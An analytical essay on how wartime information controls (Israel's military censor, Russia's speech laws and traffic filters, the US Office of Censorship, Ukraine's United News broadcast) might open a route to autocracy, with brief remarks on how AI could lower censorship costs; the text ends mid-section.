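# Wartime information control as a route to AI-enabled autocracy

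## Wartime information control and the route to autocracy it might open

Wartime information control means the laws, bodies, staff and technology that a state uses in war to restrict, coordinate or shape what its public hears. Ukraine's merged television news is a current example. On 25 February 2022, a day after Russia began its full-scale invasion and Ukraine imposed martial law, the culture ministry announced a round-the-clock news programme that several national channels would produce together and broadcast simultaneously. A presidential decree of 19 March then merged the general-interest national channels into one platform, United News, for the period of martial law. *Efforts to counteract information aggression* (Richter, 2022) records the stated reasons as countering Russian misinformation and conveying "the truth about the war". On 4 April the state broadcasting concern took three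 national channels outside the project off terrestrial television, and they lost about 40 percent of their audience. Parliament responded ten days later that Ukraine had no right to copy "totalitarian practices of the aggressor state". United News was still running in October 2026, when the Ukrainian news site Главком reported in *Телемарафон отримає ще 100 млн грн попри економію бюджетних коштів* (2026) that the project would get another 100 million hryvnias of public money.

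Ukraine has not become an autocracy as a result. Its public debate remains essentially pluralistic, according to SCEEUS's *Between Freedom and Censorship*, a study from a Stockholm centre for East European affairs, which points to independent websites, a separate public broadcaster and working investigative reporters. Still, a government that can put one programme on most of the main channels holds a tool that a less scrupulous government would want, and the legal limit on that tool is the end of a war whose date nobody knows. The fear is that controls of this kind open a route from democracy to autocracy. As a hypothesis, the route has four steps:

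1. Build: a state at war creates the capacity to control information.
2. Survival: the capacity outlasts the emergency that justified it.
3. Repurposing: those in power turn it on the home public for political ends.
4. Entrenchment: it works well enough there to keep the ruler in place.

Two existing theories bear on the middle of the route. Robert Higgs's ratchet effect holds that government power grows in a crisis and shrinks only part of the way back, and Coyne and Hall's boomerang effect holds that methods of control used on foreign populations return home. Neither implies that the whole route is likely. Any of the steps can fail, and the chance that a given war leads all the way to the end is a product of four probabilities:

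P(route) = P(B) × P(S | B) × P(R | B, S) × P(E | B, S, R)

The letters stand for build, survival, repurposing and entrenchment, and the bar means "given that". For instance, P(S | B) is the chance that the capacity survives, given that the state built it. The formula is the chain rule of probability, which does not assume that the steps are independent, since each term is conditional on the earlier steps.

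The numbers below are invented and serve only to show how the formula behaves.

| Invented case | Build | Survival | Repurposing | Entrenchment | Whole route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 3.6% |
| Controls hardly ever entrench anyone | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.36% |
| Last three steps somewhat likelier | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 8.1% |

In the starting case, a state at war nearly always builds the capacity and keeps it half the time, but the whole route has only a 3.6 percent chance because the product of the probabilities can't exceed the smallest one. If controls hardly ever entrench anyone, a long list of wartime bureaus that outlived their wars would support concerns about waste or civil liberties but would be only weak evidence for a route to autocracy. Modest increases in three probabilities, however, would more than double the overall chance.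 The risk also accumulates over many wars. With twenty independent wars at 3.6 percent each, the odds would be slightly better than even that at least one ends in an entrenched ruler.

The formula is a simplification, which matters when applying it to historical cases. A ruler can skip the survival step by misusing the controls during the war or by never ending the emergency. Hungary's government kept successive states of emergency in force from 2015, over migration, then Covid-19, then the war in Ukraine, as the Israel Democracy Institute describes in *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective*. (A state of emergency, of which martial law is one form, is a legal condition that temporarily gives the executive extra powers.) A ruler who has wartime controls may also stay in power for other reasons, such as a divided opposition or a good economy. Those cases do not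 belong in the last term, though they look much the same from outside.

AI could change any of the four terms. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI systems do not originate authoritarian practices but can aggravate them by "extending reach, reducing cost, and obscuring accountability". Lower cost most directly affects the build step, since a state that could never have staffed a large censorship office might afford software that reads and sorts what people post. AI could make survival more or less likely. A system with few employees has a small budget that parliament can easily overlook, but it also has fewer employees with jobs to defend when the war ends.

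Repurposing wartime information controls has always depended on the cooperation of censors, journalists, officials and soldiers, who could refuse to help. Software that does their work removes some of those chances to refuse. This is also the central worry about AI-enabled coups, in which a small group would seize power by using machines to do what people might have refused to do. For entrenchment, the question is how well an AI persuasion system (a model set up to change people's views through written messages or conversation) works on a public that can still hear other views.

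### The instruments, and why democracies accept them

Wartime states control information mainly through prior censorship, unified news programming and influence operations. Prior censorship is official review of material before publication, with power to ban or cut it. Unlike punishment after publication, it prevents the public from seeing what was removed and judging whether the removal was justified. Unified news programming is a single news broadcast that several channels produce or carry together under state coordination. Officials can shape it without banning anything, by influencing the schedule, the guests and the choice of stories. An influence operation is an organised campaign, often with a hidden source, to change what a chosen audience believes or does. Armies run these routinely. Ukraine's wartime list of information that journalists may not disclose includes details of the country's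 own past, current and planned information and psychological operations.

Democracies have serious reasons for accepting wartime information controls, and the strongest is the safety of troops and civilians. The standard American authority is the Supreme Court's *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), which struck down a state law that let judges shut down "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspapers. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that freedom of the press meant chiefly freedom from prior restraint. Even so, he thought no one would question that a government might stop publication of "the sailing dates of transports or the number and location of troops". This exception carries weight because the judgment is otherwise hostile to censorship.

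Missiles and phone cameras have made more kinds of information dangerous to publish in wartime. The Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Recommendations for journalists regarding the organization of work at military facilities* (2022) explains the danger of each kind. The exact address or a recognisable photograph of a missile strike site lets the enemy correct its aim. News that a weapon has arrived lets the enemy adapt to it. Even talk of negotiations over arms gives Russia a chance to disrupt the contract and discredit the supplier.

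Israel applied similar rules during the war with Iran that began in late February 2026. Lax (2026), in *The Truth About Israel's Wartime Censorship*, defends them as a standard measure that stops Iranian gunners from learning impact sites and interceptor positions, and notes that CNN could still publish footage of attacks, though it could not livestream while missiles were falling. Lax writes for a pro-Israel media watchdog, and the article is advocacy that rests largely on the word of a CNN correspondent and a former military spokesman. It opens by quoting a news manager who had told another outlet that "our coverage of the war is not truthful". Lax's defence and the manager's statement can both be correct, because hiding strike locations from the enemy also keeps citizens from seeing how often the defences fail.

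Enemy disinformation is another reason for governments to control information in wartime. The Ukrainian military, itself a party to the war, said Russia was producing dozens of fakes a day in 2022 about surrendering units and abandoned positions. According to SCEEUS, Russian secret services also used channels on the messaging network Telegram to recruit young Ukrainians for sabotage, including setting fire to army vehicles. A government facing such threats has a case for a trusted common source of news, and in the first months of the invasion both the public and most journalists welcomed United News as one.

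Wartime governments also manage information to protect morale. *Wojenna strategia informacyjna Ukrainy* (Dyner and Piechowska, 2022) describes how the Ukrainian president's office coordinated statements by ministries, the General Staff and local authorities to keep them consistent and maintain morale among the population and the army. This motive is legitimate, since a country that expects to lose may stop fighting, but it is also the justification with the fewest natural limits. A censor who removes a grid reference can show an independent judge how the enemy would have used it, whereas nearly any bad news about a government can lower morale, including news that voters need. In 2026, some Gulf states under Iranian attack restricted "demoralizing or false reports" as a single category.

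### When a wartime power counts as repurposed

Domestic repurposing means use of a wartime information power or body on the home public for ends other than the military one that justified it. The phrase is easy to throw at any government that does something objectionable in or after a war, so it needs tests. There are four:

- Is it the same body, law or tool that the state created or expanded for the war?
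- Is the use outside the military purpose?
- Do incumbents gain from it?
- Would it have happened without the war?

ARTICLE 19's *Johannesburg Principles on National Security, Freedom of Expression and Access to Information* (1996), which a group of experts in law and human rights adopted in October 1995, set a standard for judging the purpose of a restriction. They are not a treaty, though UN special rapporteurs on free expression have endorsed them. Under Principle 2, a national security restriction is legitimate only if its "genuine purpose and demonstrable effect" is to protect the country's existence or territory against force, or its capacity to respond to force. The same principle lists illegitimate purposes, among them sparing a government embarrassment, concealing how public institutions work, entrenching an ideology and suppressing industrial unrest. Principle 3 lets a state go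 further in an officially proclaimed emergency that threatens the life of the country, but only as far as the situation strictly requires. Principle 23 permits prior censorship on security grounds only in such an emergency. The government bears the burden of proof.

The Ukrainian military's own guidance gives mixed results on these tests. Most of its prohibitions concern unit names, coordinates and planned operations, and they pass any reasonable test of military purpose. But the document also tells journalists not to fact-check public statements by law enforcement agencies and special services, "Because it is war." It asks them to refrain from public assessments of operations and logistics, and not to question the army's decisions even in private. These requests protect institutions from scrutiny more than they protect soldiers. The guidance would plainly not exist without the war. Whether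 incumbents gain from it is much less clear, since the main beneficiary is the army command and no election has tested the effect. On these facts, the guidance has drifted beyond its purpose, but there isn't enough evidence to show that anyone turned it to political advantage.

The hardest question is usually whether the same thing would have happened without the war. Ukraine's National Security and Defence Council closed three television stations with pro-Russian leanings before the full-scale invasion, so the state could take channels off the air without martial law. But Ukraine had been fighting Russia since 2014, so it is hard even to define "without the war." The best available evidence is often a comparison with what the same government did before the emergency, or with what similar governments did in peacetime. Skipping this comparison tends to exaggerate the danger, because leaders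 with authoritarian habits also censor and spread propaganda when there is no war.

### The kind of autocracy at the end of the route

Autocratization is a substantial decline in a country's democratic institutions, whether sudden or gradual. The Israel Democracy Institute defines it more narrowly as an intentional and incremental process that dismantles democracy from within, which is now the usual pattern. The broader definition suits war better because leaders with emergency powers are also tempted to take full control at once, as South Korea's president tried and failed to do when he declared martial law on 3 December 2024.

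Information control matters most in an informational autocracy, where the ruler relies mainly on controlling what people believe about him and uses little open violence. The economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman, who developed the theory, argue in *Informational Autocrats* (2019) that ordinary citizens cannot observe whether a ruler is competent. They judge by their living standards, by state propaganda and by what a small, well-informed elite tells them through independent media. If they conclude that he is incompetent, they overthrow him. An incompetent ruler can therefore survive by buying or censoring the elite and by blaming bad times on outside forces, but this costs money that could have gone toward living standards. In Guriev and Treisman's *A theory of informational autocracy* (2020), he can also pay for police to put down uprisings.

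Mass violence often serves a ruler worse than controlling information, because it exposes what the ruler wants to hide. In Ukraine in 2000, a tape that seemed to implicate President Leonid Kuchma in a journalist's killing set off protests that eventually led to the Orange Revolution. Of 46 crackdowns on unarmed protest between 1989 and 2011 that each killed more than 25 people, 30 percent stirred further mobilisation at home and 17 percent prompted defections from the security forces. Rulers appear to have adapted by killing less. Among dictators who lasted at least five years, 62 percent of those who took power in the 1980s had more than ten political killings a year on their record, compared with 28 percent of those who took power in the 2000s.

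War gives an informational autocrat a respectable reason to censor openly. In peacetime, open censorship is self-defeating because it reveals that the ruler has something to hide, so such rulers prefer quiet methods. Lee Kuan Yew won over newspaper shareholders in Singapore, and Alberto Fujimori's government bribed television stations in Peru. The wartime advantage may not last, because people learn to discount a source that they know the state controls. Trust in United News fell from 69 percent in 2022 to 36 percent in 2024. On this reasoning, an influence operation with a hidden source would suit an informational autocrat best in wartime, and a merged news channel under its own logo would suit him least.

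The theory also implies that the route is hardest to complete in the richest democracies. Guriev and Treisman conclude that democracy is the only stable outcome there, because the educated public is generally too large to buy off and private media cost too much to censor. Informational autocracy becomes possible at middling levels of development, if the state can dominate what reaches ordinary citizens. Cheaper censorship and propaganda would presumably make it possible in richer countries too, although the theory does not quantify how much richer. The survey evidence behind the theory suggests that the deception is real but limited. In countries with little press freedom, people without a university education were more likely than graduates to believe that their media were free, but the largest gap was almost 8 percentage points.

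Informational autocrats can also return to open repression, as Turkey's government may have done after the 2016 coup attempt, when it detained tens of thousands of people. The research offers little guidance on how these rulers talk in wartime. Guriev and Treisman compared the speeches of dictators, informational autocrats and democrats, and found that informational autocrats sounded like democrats, talking a lot about the economy and using few words related to violence. But their comparison excluded wartime speeches.

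## Censorship: how wartime states decide what may be published

Wartime censorship requires someone to decide whether a story would help the enemy. In Israel an army officer decides before publication. In Russia authors must guess, and a prosecutor may later decide that they guessed wrong. In the United States from 1941 to 1945, editors decided for themselves, with advice from a government office that had no power to punish them. All three states clearly built the capacity to control information, which is the first step of the route. They differ in how easily a politician could misuse that capacity and in how much of it remains when the fighting stops.

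### Israel: an officer reads it first

Israel's censorship system predates the state. British forces began controlling the Arabic press in Palestine in the 1930s, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Israel's Censor Unit Revs Up* (2026), and the British administration later gave the censor wide powers in the *Defence Emergency Regulations* (1945). Regulation 97 let the censor order any editor, printer or author to submit material before printing it. Regulation 88 let him ban any publication that he thought likely to harm defence, public safety or public order, and made it an offence to possess a banned publication. Regulation 98 forbade publishers to print anything that might show a reader that material had been cut, which ruled out the blank columns that newspapers elsewhere have used as a protest. Regulation 100 let the censor seize the presses.

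Israel took over these rules in 1948 with the rest of British Mandate law, and the power to appoint the censor passed to the defence minister. The chief censor is an army officer whose unit belongs to the Military Intelligence Directorate. A 1988 general order, which the CNN correspondent Oren Liebermann quotes in *How international news outlets report under Israel's military censor during wartime*, requires anyone who publishes on state security to submit the material to the censor first.

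An Israeli editor checks a story against the censor's six-page list of security subjects and decides whether to submit it. The censor, whom journalists can reach by WhatsApp, clears the story, cuts it or bans it. The outlet publishes whatever survives and is not allowed to tell its audience that the censor intervened. The censor's staff also look for stories that editors failed to submit. +972 Magazine's *Israeli military censor bans highest number of articles in over a decade* reports that in 2023 they found 3,415 such items, plus 414 that outlets had published in breach of the censor's orders. +972 is an Israeli online magazine that opposes the system and must itself submit articles. According to The Intercept (2023), foreign reporters must sign a promise to comply before they can get a visa, although the New York Times told The Intercept that it does not submit its coverage.

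The censor can have journalists prosecuted and can fine, suspend or close an outlet, but +972 knew of no such case in recent years. The reason seems to be an agreement between newspaper editors and the state. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Enough with the Censorship?* says that under this agreement the censor gives up prosecutions and the outlets get a quick, confidential appeal to a committee of three. The agreement has weakened during the wars with Iran. In 2026 police detained several journalists over the rules on filming missile strikes, and the national security minister, Itamar Ben-Gvir, promised a "determined and tough police force" for offenders.

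The main legal limit on Israel's military censor comes from a 1989 High Court ruling, *Schnitzer v. Chief Military Censor*. In 1988 the newspaper Ha-Ir wrote an article criticising the performance of the outgoing head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. The censor rejected three versions and cut 32 paragraphs from the fourth, though the two sides had narrowed the dispute to 18 by the time the case was heard. He argued that criticism of the Mossad's head would in itself damage the Mossad's work, especially with foreign agencies. The court rejected this and allowed publication. It held that the censor may act only if he proves a "near certainty" that publication would do substantial and grave harm to security. The 1945 wording had required only his opinion. In 1966, the army's chief lawyer had ruled that the censor must use his own judgement and not take orders from outside.

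### The rules on missile strikes

The 2026 war with Iran brought tighter rules. On 5 March the chief censor, Netanel Kula, told journalists to submit anything about impact sites, interceptor stocks, the readiness of air defences and operational weaknesses, along with photographs and video. He said the purpose was "to prevent assistance to the enemy during wartime" (Ziv 2026, *How Israel is censoring damage reporting about the war on Iran*). In June the army went further and barred media from giving exact numbers of enemy missiles, though they could speak of "individual" or "dozens" of them (Gann 2026, *Israels Armee verschickt neue Zensurvorgaben an Journalisten*).

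The need to keep Iran from correcting its aim justifies some of the censor's decisions better than others. Ziv describes a missile that hit its target while fragments struck a nearby school building, and the media could report only the damage to the school. The censor also blocked footage of a failed interception, as well as long-exposure night photographs of interceptor launches, though the photographs gave no precise location. The failed interception is the hardest case, since the footage would have informed both Iran's planners and the Israeli public. Liebermann notes that after October 2023 broadcasters could freely show interceptions of Hamas rockets. Iran's ballistic missiles are more dangerous, which may justify the stricter treatment.

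### Political use or more war news?

Since 2011 +972 has collected yearly figures, which the censor supplies voluntarily in response to information requests.

| Year | Submitted | Banned | Partly cut | Share banned or cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 13,396 | 247 | 2,190 | 18% |
| 2017 | 11,035 | 271 | 2,087 | 21% |
| 2023 | 10,527 | 613 | 2,703 | 31% |
| 2024 | 20,770 | 1,635 | 6,265 | 38% |
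| 2025 | 17,176 | 753 | 4,974 | 33% |

The first two rows come from Protothema's *IDF Military censor banned nearly 300 articles last year* (2018). The 2024 figures come from +972 Magazine's *Breaking new records, Israel sees unprecedented spike in media censorship* (2025). The 2025 figures come from *15 articles par jour* (2026), a French translation of a later +972 article by Haggai Matar. The 2025 rate is 5,727 interventions (753 plus 4,974) divided by 17,176 submissions.

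The simplest explanation for the rise is that wars produce more news of the kind that a military censor reads. Oren Persico, a writer at the Israeli media magazine The Seventh Eye, told the Columbia Journalism Review that "there are just more things to censor". Late in 2023 Guy Lurie of the Israel Democracy Institute made a similar point to The Intercept, arguing that the censor was intervening at a normal rate once one allowed for the flood of submissions. (The 6,500 censored items he cited for the war's first eleven weeks are hard to square with the censor's own total of 3,316 for the whole of 2023.)

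The yearly figures only partly support this. From 2017 to 2025, interventions rose about 2.4 times and submissions only about 1.6 times. At the 2017 rate, the censor would have banned or cut roughly 3,670 of the items submitted in 2025, about 2,060 fewer than it did. The additional interventions could still have an innocent explanation. Wartime stories contain more troop positions, weapons and impact sites than peacetime ones, so a censor who applied an unchanged standard would cut a larger share of them. Editors also lower the rate when they submit everything out of caution or stop proposing stories that have no chance of approval.

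The censor's activity has also fallen after earlier wars. The censor intervened 3,719 times in 2014, the year of a large Israeli offensive in Gaza. By 2020 the number had fallen to 1,519, a ten-year low, according to figures in +972 Magazine's *freedom of the press* archive. The magazine reported further lows in 2022 and in September 2023, weeks before the Hamas attack. Under the ratchet effect, interventions would settle at a higher level after each war. The figures do not show this, although the censor's power itself has hardly changed since 1945.

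A larger problem is that totals like these might never reveal political censorship. A prime minister who wanted protection would need the censor to stop perhaps ten stories a year, too few to notice among 5,727. The evidence of political pressure therefore comes from individual cases. In November 2023 Haaretz reported, in a story relayed by The Jerusalem Post, that the then chief censor, Kobi Mandelblit, had told senior officers that Benjamin Netanyahu was pressing him to block reports without a security reason and wanted to remove him. At least one request concerned a private matter about Netanyahu and his wife. The censor blocked that report and recorded the couple's safety as the reason. Netanyahu denied pressuring him. Matar's article adds that Kula, three months after replacing Mandelblit in 2025, reportedly suppressed stories about Netanyahu's son buying a home abroad, though the news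 came out anyway. Journalists have also complained that the censor blocks a report for one outlet and allows another to publish it. Several of these accounts are second-hand, and the location of a prime minister's family can be a real security matter.

A better-documented test came in November 2026, a month after a general election. Kan, the public broadcaster, planned to air an investigation into the "mosquito procedure", in which soldiers allegedly sent Palestinian civilians and detainees to check buildings and tunnels in Gaza ahead of the troops. The defence minister, Israel Katz, publicly asked the chief censor to stop it. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Кац, Либерман и Смотрич требуют от военной цензуры запретить показ расследования телеканала* (2026), he argued that the programme could reveal the army's methods, damage the reputation of soldiers and expose them to prosecution abroad. Only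 the first reason is relevant under the High Court's test. In *הנזק בהסתרת האמת* (2026), the journalist Ronen Bergman wrote that Katz had exceeded his authority and had not even claimed that the allegations were false. The censor had probably cleared the report already, according to The Times of Israel's *Defense minister seeks to censor Kan report on IDF use of human* (2026), and Kan broadcast it, according to The Yeshiva World's *ON-AIR BREAKDOWN* (2026).

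Monthly figures would help separate the two explanations by showing whether cuts follow offensives or elections, but the censor refuses to break its totals down by month, outlet or reason. Durgham, Othman and Massalha, who monitor the press for the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), could make that comparison for border decisions because they count cases themselves. Their *Israeli restrictions on foreign press surged during election month* (2026) lists at least ten foreign journalists whom Israel barred or deported in October 2026, compared with six in the previous nine months.

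Someone independent also needs to read what the censor removed. A retired judge with security clearance could draw 400 of the 5,727 items at random, apply the near-certainty test to each and estimate, to within about five percentage points, the share that failed. But if 1 percent of all cuts protected politicians, the sample would contain only about four such cuts, so the judge should also read every censored story that mentions a minister or a minister's family. The lawyer Or Sadan, who works with +972 on the requests, has called for censorship decisions to be reviewed afterwards.

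If the wars ended, the censor's unit would keep its legal powers and its access to the state archives. The archives sent it 3,422 files for review in 2025, and in the past it has hidden documents that had long been open to the public. Self-censorship would probably remain too, but the censor probably did not cause most of it. CPJ's *Under the radar* (2025) cites a study by the Israeli think tank Molad, which found that only 3 percent of Channel 12's coverage in the first six months of the Gaza war mentioned the humanitarian crisis there. The censor's rules did not require this omission. +972 has every reason to blame the censor, but it blames the journalists, who it says chose to leave Gaza out. Public opinion presumably contributed, since Persico says the audience would prefer harsher censorship.

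### Russia: prosecution and filters

Russia relies on punishment after publication, so an editor has no officer to submit a doubtful article to and no committee to appeal to. On 4 March 2022, eight days into the full-scale invasion, parliament passed and Vladimir Putin signed a law with two main offences. The first is knowingly spreading "false information" about the armed forces, which carries up to fifteen years in prison if the court finds grave consequences. The second is "discrediting" the armed forces, which brings a fine the first time and can bring a criminal charge for a repeat within a year. Amendments in 2023 raised the penalties and extended the law's protection to volunteer units such as the Wagner mercenary group.

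In practice, "false" came to mean anything that contradicted the defence ministry. The communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, had already told the media to rely on official sources and to stop calling the operation a war or an invasion. Prosecutors could also have websites blocked without a court order. Ekho Moskvy, a liberal radio station, and the television channel TV Rain went off the air within about a week of the invasion, and the newspaper Novaya Gazeta suspended publication at the end of March.

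OVD-Info, a Russian group that tracks political prosecutions, counted more than 5,000 administrative cases for discrediting the army in 2022. By late 2024 it had counted more than 1,000 people facing criminal charges over anti-war speech or protest, including charges under other laws. That is a small number in a country of more than 140 million people, but a law can frighten the public without many prosecutions. Alexei Gorinov, a Moscow district councillor, was sentenced to seven years after he objected at a council meeting to holding a children's drawing contest while children were dying in Ukraine. His case showed other local politicians how little it took to be imprisoned.

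States also block websites and apps, because prosecutors cannot easily reach people who publish from abroad. When Russia tried to block the messaging app Telegram in 2018, internet providers cut off millions of unrelated addresses and Telegram kept working. A 2019 law then required providers to install filtering equipment that the regulator, Roskomnadzor, supplies and controls. The equipment inspects traffic to identify the service it belongs to, and can slow or drop it. When Roskomnadzor used it to slow Twitter in March 2021, the filter also caught microsoft.com, because that address contains Twitter's short address, t.co. Within three weeks of the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Roskomnadzor had blocked Facebook, Twitter and Instagram. The filters are an early kind of automated censorship, and because providers' engineers no longer carry out the blocking, they no longer have the chance to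 refuse.

Russia later restricted messaging apps. Roskomnadzor blocked Signal in August 2024 and limited voice calls on WhatsApp and Telegram a year later, citing fraud and terrorism. From September 2025 the state required new phones to carry Max, a Russian messenger. In February 2026 the authorities cut off WhatsApp and began to slow Telegram. Pro-war bloggers complained that soldiers at the front depended on Telegram.

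Judged by the four tests for domestic repurposing, Russia gives a mixed result:

- **Same tool.** The speech offences are a product of the war. The filters came three years before the full-scale invasion.
- **Outside the military purpose.** Gorinov's remark disclosed nothing that Ukraine could use, and fraud is a police matter. Slowing an app that troops relied on arguably hurt the army.
- **Gain to incumbents.** The law on false information removed some of the last opposition politicians still at liberty in Russia, including Ilya Yashin, whom a court sentenced to eight and a half years in December 2022.
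- **Without the war.** Much of this would probably have happened anyway. The state had imprisoned the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in early 2021 and outlawed his organisations as extremist that summer.

Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries' political liberties, had classed Russia as "not free" since its 2005 report, so Russia's case is not evidence that wartime censorship turns a democracy into an autocracy. It does show how fast the tools of censorship can grow when no court or parliament blocks them, and the war probably made the punishments much harsher.

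### The United States, 1941–1945: asking editors

President Franklin Roosevelt created the Office of Censorship on 19 December 1941, twelve days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, and put Byron Price, the executive news editor of the Associated Press, in charge. Congress had given the government the power to censor letters, cables and broadcasts that crossed the border, but Price had no such power over the domestic press. At its peak the office employed more than 14,000 people, nearly all of whom read mail or monitored messages.

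Price's code, first published in January 1942, listed subjects that newspapers should leave out unless a responsible official released them, including troop and ship movements, war production and the president's travels. Editors were to ask themselves whether they would want a fact if they were the enemy. A separate code for radio covered weather reports, which could help submarines, and listeners' musical requests, which a spy might use to send a signal. Editors in doubt could telephone the office at any hour for an opinion, but they made the decision themselves. When a paper broke the code, Price's staff wrote or telephoned.

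Compliance was high. The historian Michael Sweeney concluded in *Secrets of Victory* (2001) that no print journalist, and only one radio journalist, deliberately broke the code after learning of it and understanding its purpose. In 1943 the office quietly asked editors to avoid mentioning atomic energy or uranium, and the press largely complied, unaware that it was helping to keep the atomic bomb project secret.

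This was easier than it looks because the armed forces controlled much of the news at its source and the threat of prosecution under the Espionage Act backed the code. Correspondents who travelled with the forces had to submit their copy to military censors. After the Chicago Tribune published a story in June 1942 implying that the navy had known Japan's plans before the battle of Midway, the Justice Department took the case to a grand jury, which did not indict.

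The code left less room for political use because it did not cover opinion and Price refused to police criticism of the government. The closest thing to an exception was Roosevelt's two-week tour of war factories in September 1942. The press did not report it until he was back in Washington, a few weeks before midterm elections in which his party lost seats, and White House correspondents protested. Protecting the president's train was a real military reason for the secrecy, but it also let him choose when the public heard of the trip.

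Price ended the voluntary code on 15 August 1945, the day after President Harry Truman announced Japan's surrender, and the office closed that autumn. Several features of its design made it easy to close. Its power over international communications applied only during the war. Price and many of his press staff came from newsrooms and expected to go back to them. The law had not required editors to send copy to an official, so there was no such routine to end.

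A state could copy the code today but would probably not get the same result, because the office dealt with newspapers and radio stations whose editors it could list and telephone. Lax notes that in March 2026 the Israeli army publicly asked civilians on X not to post where missiles had landed, and Liebermann found plenty of videos showing this with a quick search.

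## Unified news programming: Ukraine's United News

A state that merges its television news decides which newsrooms produce it, whereas a censor removes items from news that others have made. According to SCEEUS, Ukraine did not directly censor independent media when martial law began, apart from the army's list of military facts to withhold. Since 2022, the government has influenced news most strongly through United News.

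### Who makes the broadcast

Before the invasion a few rich businessmen owned most of the popular channels and used them in their political fights with one another. They put those fights aside in a day. By the time President Volodymyr Zelensky's decree of 19 March 2022 ordered the national channels onto a single platform, the joint broadcast had been running for three weeks. Six producers shared the hours:

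- 1+1 Media, which belonged to Ihor Kolomoisky
- Starlight Media, the group of Viktor and Olena Pinchuk, with the channels ICTV and STB
- Inter Media Group, which belonged to Dmytro Firtash and Serhiy Lyovochkin
- Media Group Ukraine, which belonged to Rinat Akhmetov, the country's richest man
- Rada, the parliament's own channel
- Suspilne, the public broadcaster

Each newsroom fills its slots with its own presenters, reports and studio guests, and other channels carry the result in full or in part. Yaroslav Pakholchuk, chief executive of 1+1 Media, said in the Institute for War and Peace Reporting article *Has Ukraine's News Telethon Impacted Media Freedom?* that he "absolutely" did not see any censorship. He said the channels follow general security rules, such as not showing roadblocks or moving equipment.

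The group has since shrunk to four. Akhmetov left the media business in July 2022, and former employees of his news station created a new channel, We Are Ukraine, which took over his slot. Suspilne left in May 2024 and Rada in January 2026. Detector Media, a Ukrainian press monitor, cites unnamed sources who describe Andriy Yermak, then head of the president's office, as the informal curator of We Are Ukraine. If they are right, the president's closest aide influenced one of the group's newsrooms.

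Three channels with links to the opposition or to other businessmen never joined United News. Petro Poroshenko, the president whom Zelensky defeated in 2019, sold Channel 5 and Priamyi in November 2021 but kept indirect influence over them, according to SCEEUS. Espreso belongs to the son of the businessman Kostiantyn Zhevaho. The state took all three off digital terrestrial television in April 2022, and the communications service said it was implementing the Security Council's decision on a unified information policy. Espreso's editor-in-chief, Anastasia Ravva, replied that the decision contained "not one word" about disconnecting her channel. Viewers can still get the three by satellite or online.

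The two sides also disagree about whether the channels had a choice. The culture ministry told the Institute for War and Peace Reporting that all three had been invited and had refused the terms. Ravva said that Espreso had received no offer since it lost its frequency. Both statements could be true if the invitation came before April 2022, though neither side has published the terms. Espreso voluntarily carries United News from midnight to seven in the morning, which suggests that it did not object to a common broadcast in principle.

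The dispute matters because the government probably influences the programme through admission. Ihor Kulyas, a media trainer who has monitored United News for Detector Media since March 2022, found self-censorship in the newsrooms but no direct censorship. Editors who depend on the authorities for their place on air avoid topics and people the authorities dislike, a habit many of them learned earlier while working for the businessmen. In his view, whoever grants a channel its place on air also gains some control over what it shows. Under this arrangement officials don't have to give orders, so there may be none for a journalist to leak or a court to review.

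### The money

The channels asked for state support in March 2022, when their advertising income collapsed, but paid for the broadcast themselves until that autumn. In November the culture ministry made the first payments, totalling 83 million hryvnias, which covered roughly one month of running costs. The table combines Detector Media's account of the contracts with Главком's figures for 2026.

| Year | Private companies (million hryvnias) | Kinokit, which makes Rada's part (million hryvnias) |
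|---|---|---|
| 2022, November payment only | 59 | 24 |
| 2023 | 465 | 120 |
| 2024 | 594 | 105 |
| 2025 | 738 | 102 |
| 2026 | 713, or 738 with a contract expected in October | Rada had left |

The totals for private companies in 2022 and 2023 are sums of the separate contracts. Part of the increase in 2025 was a transfer. In 2024 the same media groups had received 144 million hryvnias to make programmes for FreeDom, the state's Russian-language channel, and in 2025 the government moved that sum to United News. The extra 100 million for late 2026 only brings that year's funding up to the 2025 level, but the government found the money weeks after it had postponed less urgent building projects for lack of funds.

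Some larger figures in the Ukrainian press include other spending. KP.UA's *Телемарафон продовжить працювати й у 2027 році* reports that the draft 2027 budget sets aside 1.6 billion hryvnias, 4 percent more than the year before, but that line also pays for broadcasting to foreign audiences. Channel 5, which is a party to this dispute because it lost its frequency in 2022, gave the whole amount as the price of United News in the headline *"Друг" Зеленського ціною в 1,6 мільярда* (2026). The real cost is about 738 million hryvnias, or roughly €15 million, a year. This is a small price for the main news programme of a country at war, and many governments could afford it.

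Some of the channels have come to depend on the subsidy. Inter covers all its operating costs with it, according to Detector Media, which expected Inter and We Are Ukraine to be the hardest hit if parliament ended the funding. 1+1 and Starlight would survive, but they would have to pay for their main news programmes, TSN and Fakty, themselves. Starlight is in the best position because its digital business earned around half a billion hryvnias in 2024, more than three times the 142 million it received for United News that year.

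Inter's journalists have no self-supporting channel to return to if United News ends. Its owners therefore have a commercial reason to want the broadcast to continue, whatever they think of the government, and Detector Media expected them to lobby for it. By contrast, when the American Office of Censorship closed in 1945, its press staff could return to newspapers that had kept earning money without them. To end United News, Ukraine's parliament would have to let at least one national channel fail or find another way to fund that channel. Mergers of wartime media can last long after the fighting for such reasons, as Japan's newspaper mergers did.

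Some of the money went to companies with reported links to the president's office. We Are Ukraine had the largest contracts in 2023 and 2024 and consistently charged the most per hour of programming, which it attributed to logistics, technical standards and rented equipment. Rada contracted its share of the work to Kinokit every year. The investigative outlet Bihus.Info linked Kinokit to Kyrylo Tymoshenko, a former deputy head of the president's office, and the State Audit Service opened an inspection of the 2024 contract. Rada replied that it could not make the programmes itself because its studios were in the government district, its equipment was old and it had no regional bureaus. In 2025 the four private groups received almost identical amounts, about 184.5 million hryvnias each.

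### Who appears on air

Since May 2022, Detector Media has recorded each conversation with a guest on United News and whom the guest represents. It does the same for Pershyi, Suspilne's main channel. Suspilne works under the same martial law and military reporting rules, so it is the best available guide to what United News could do differently.

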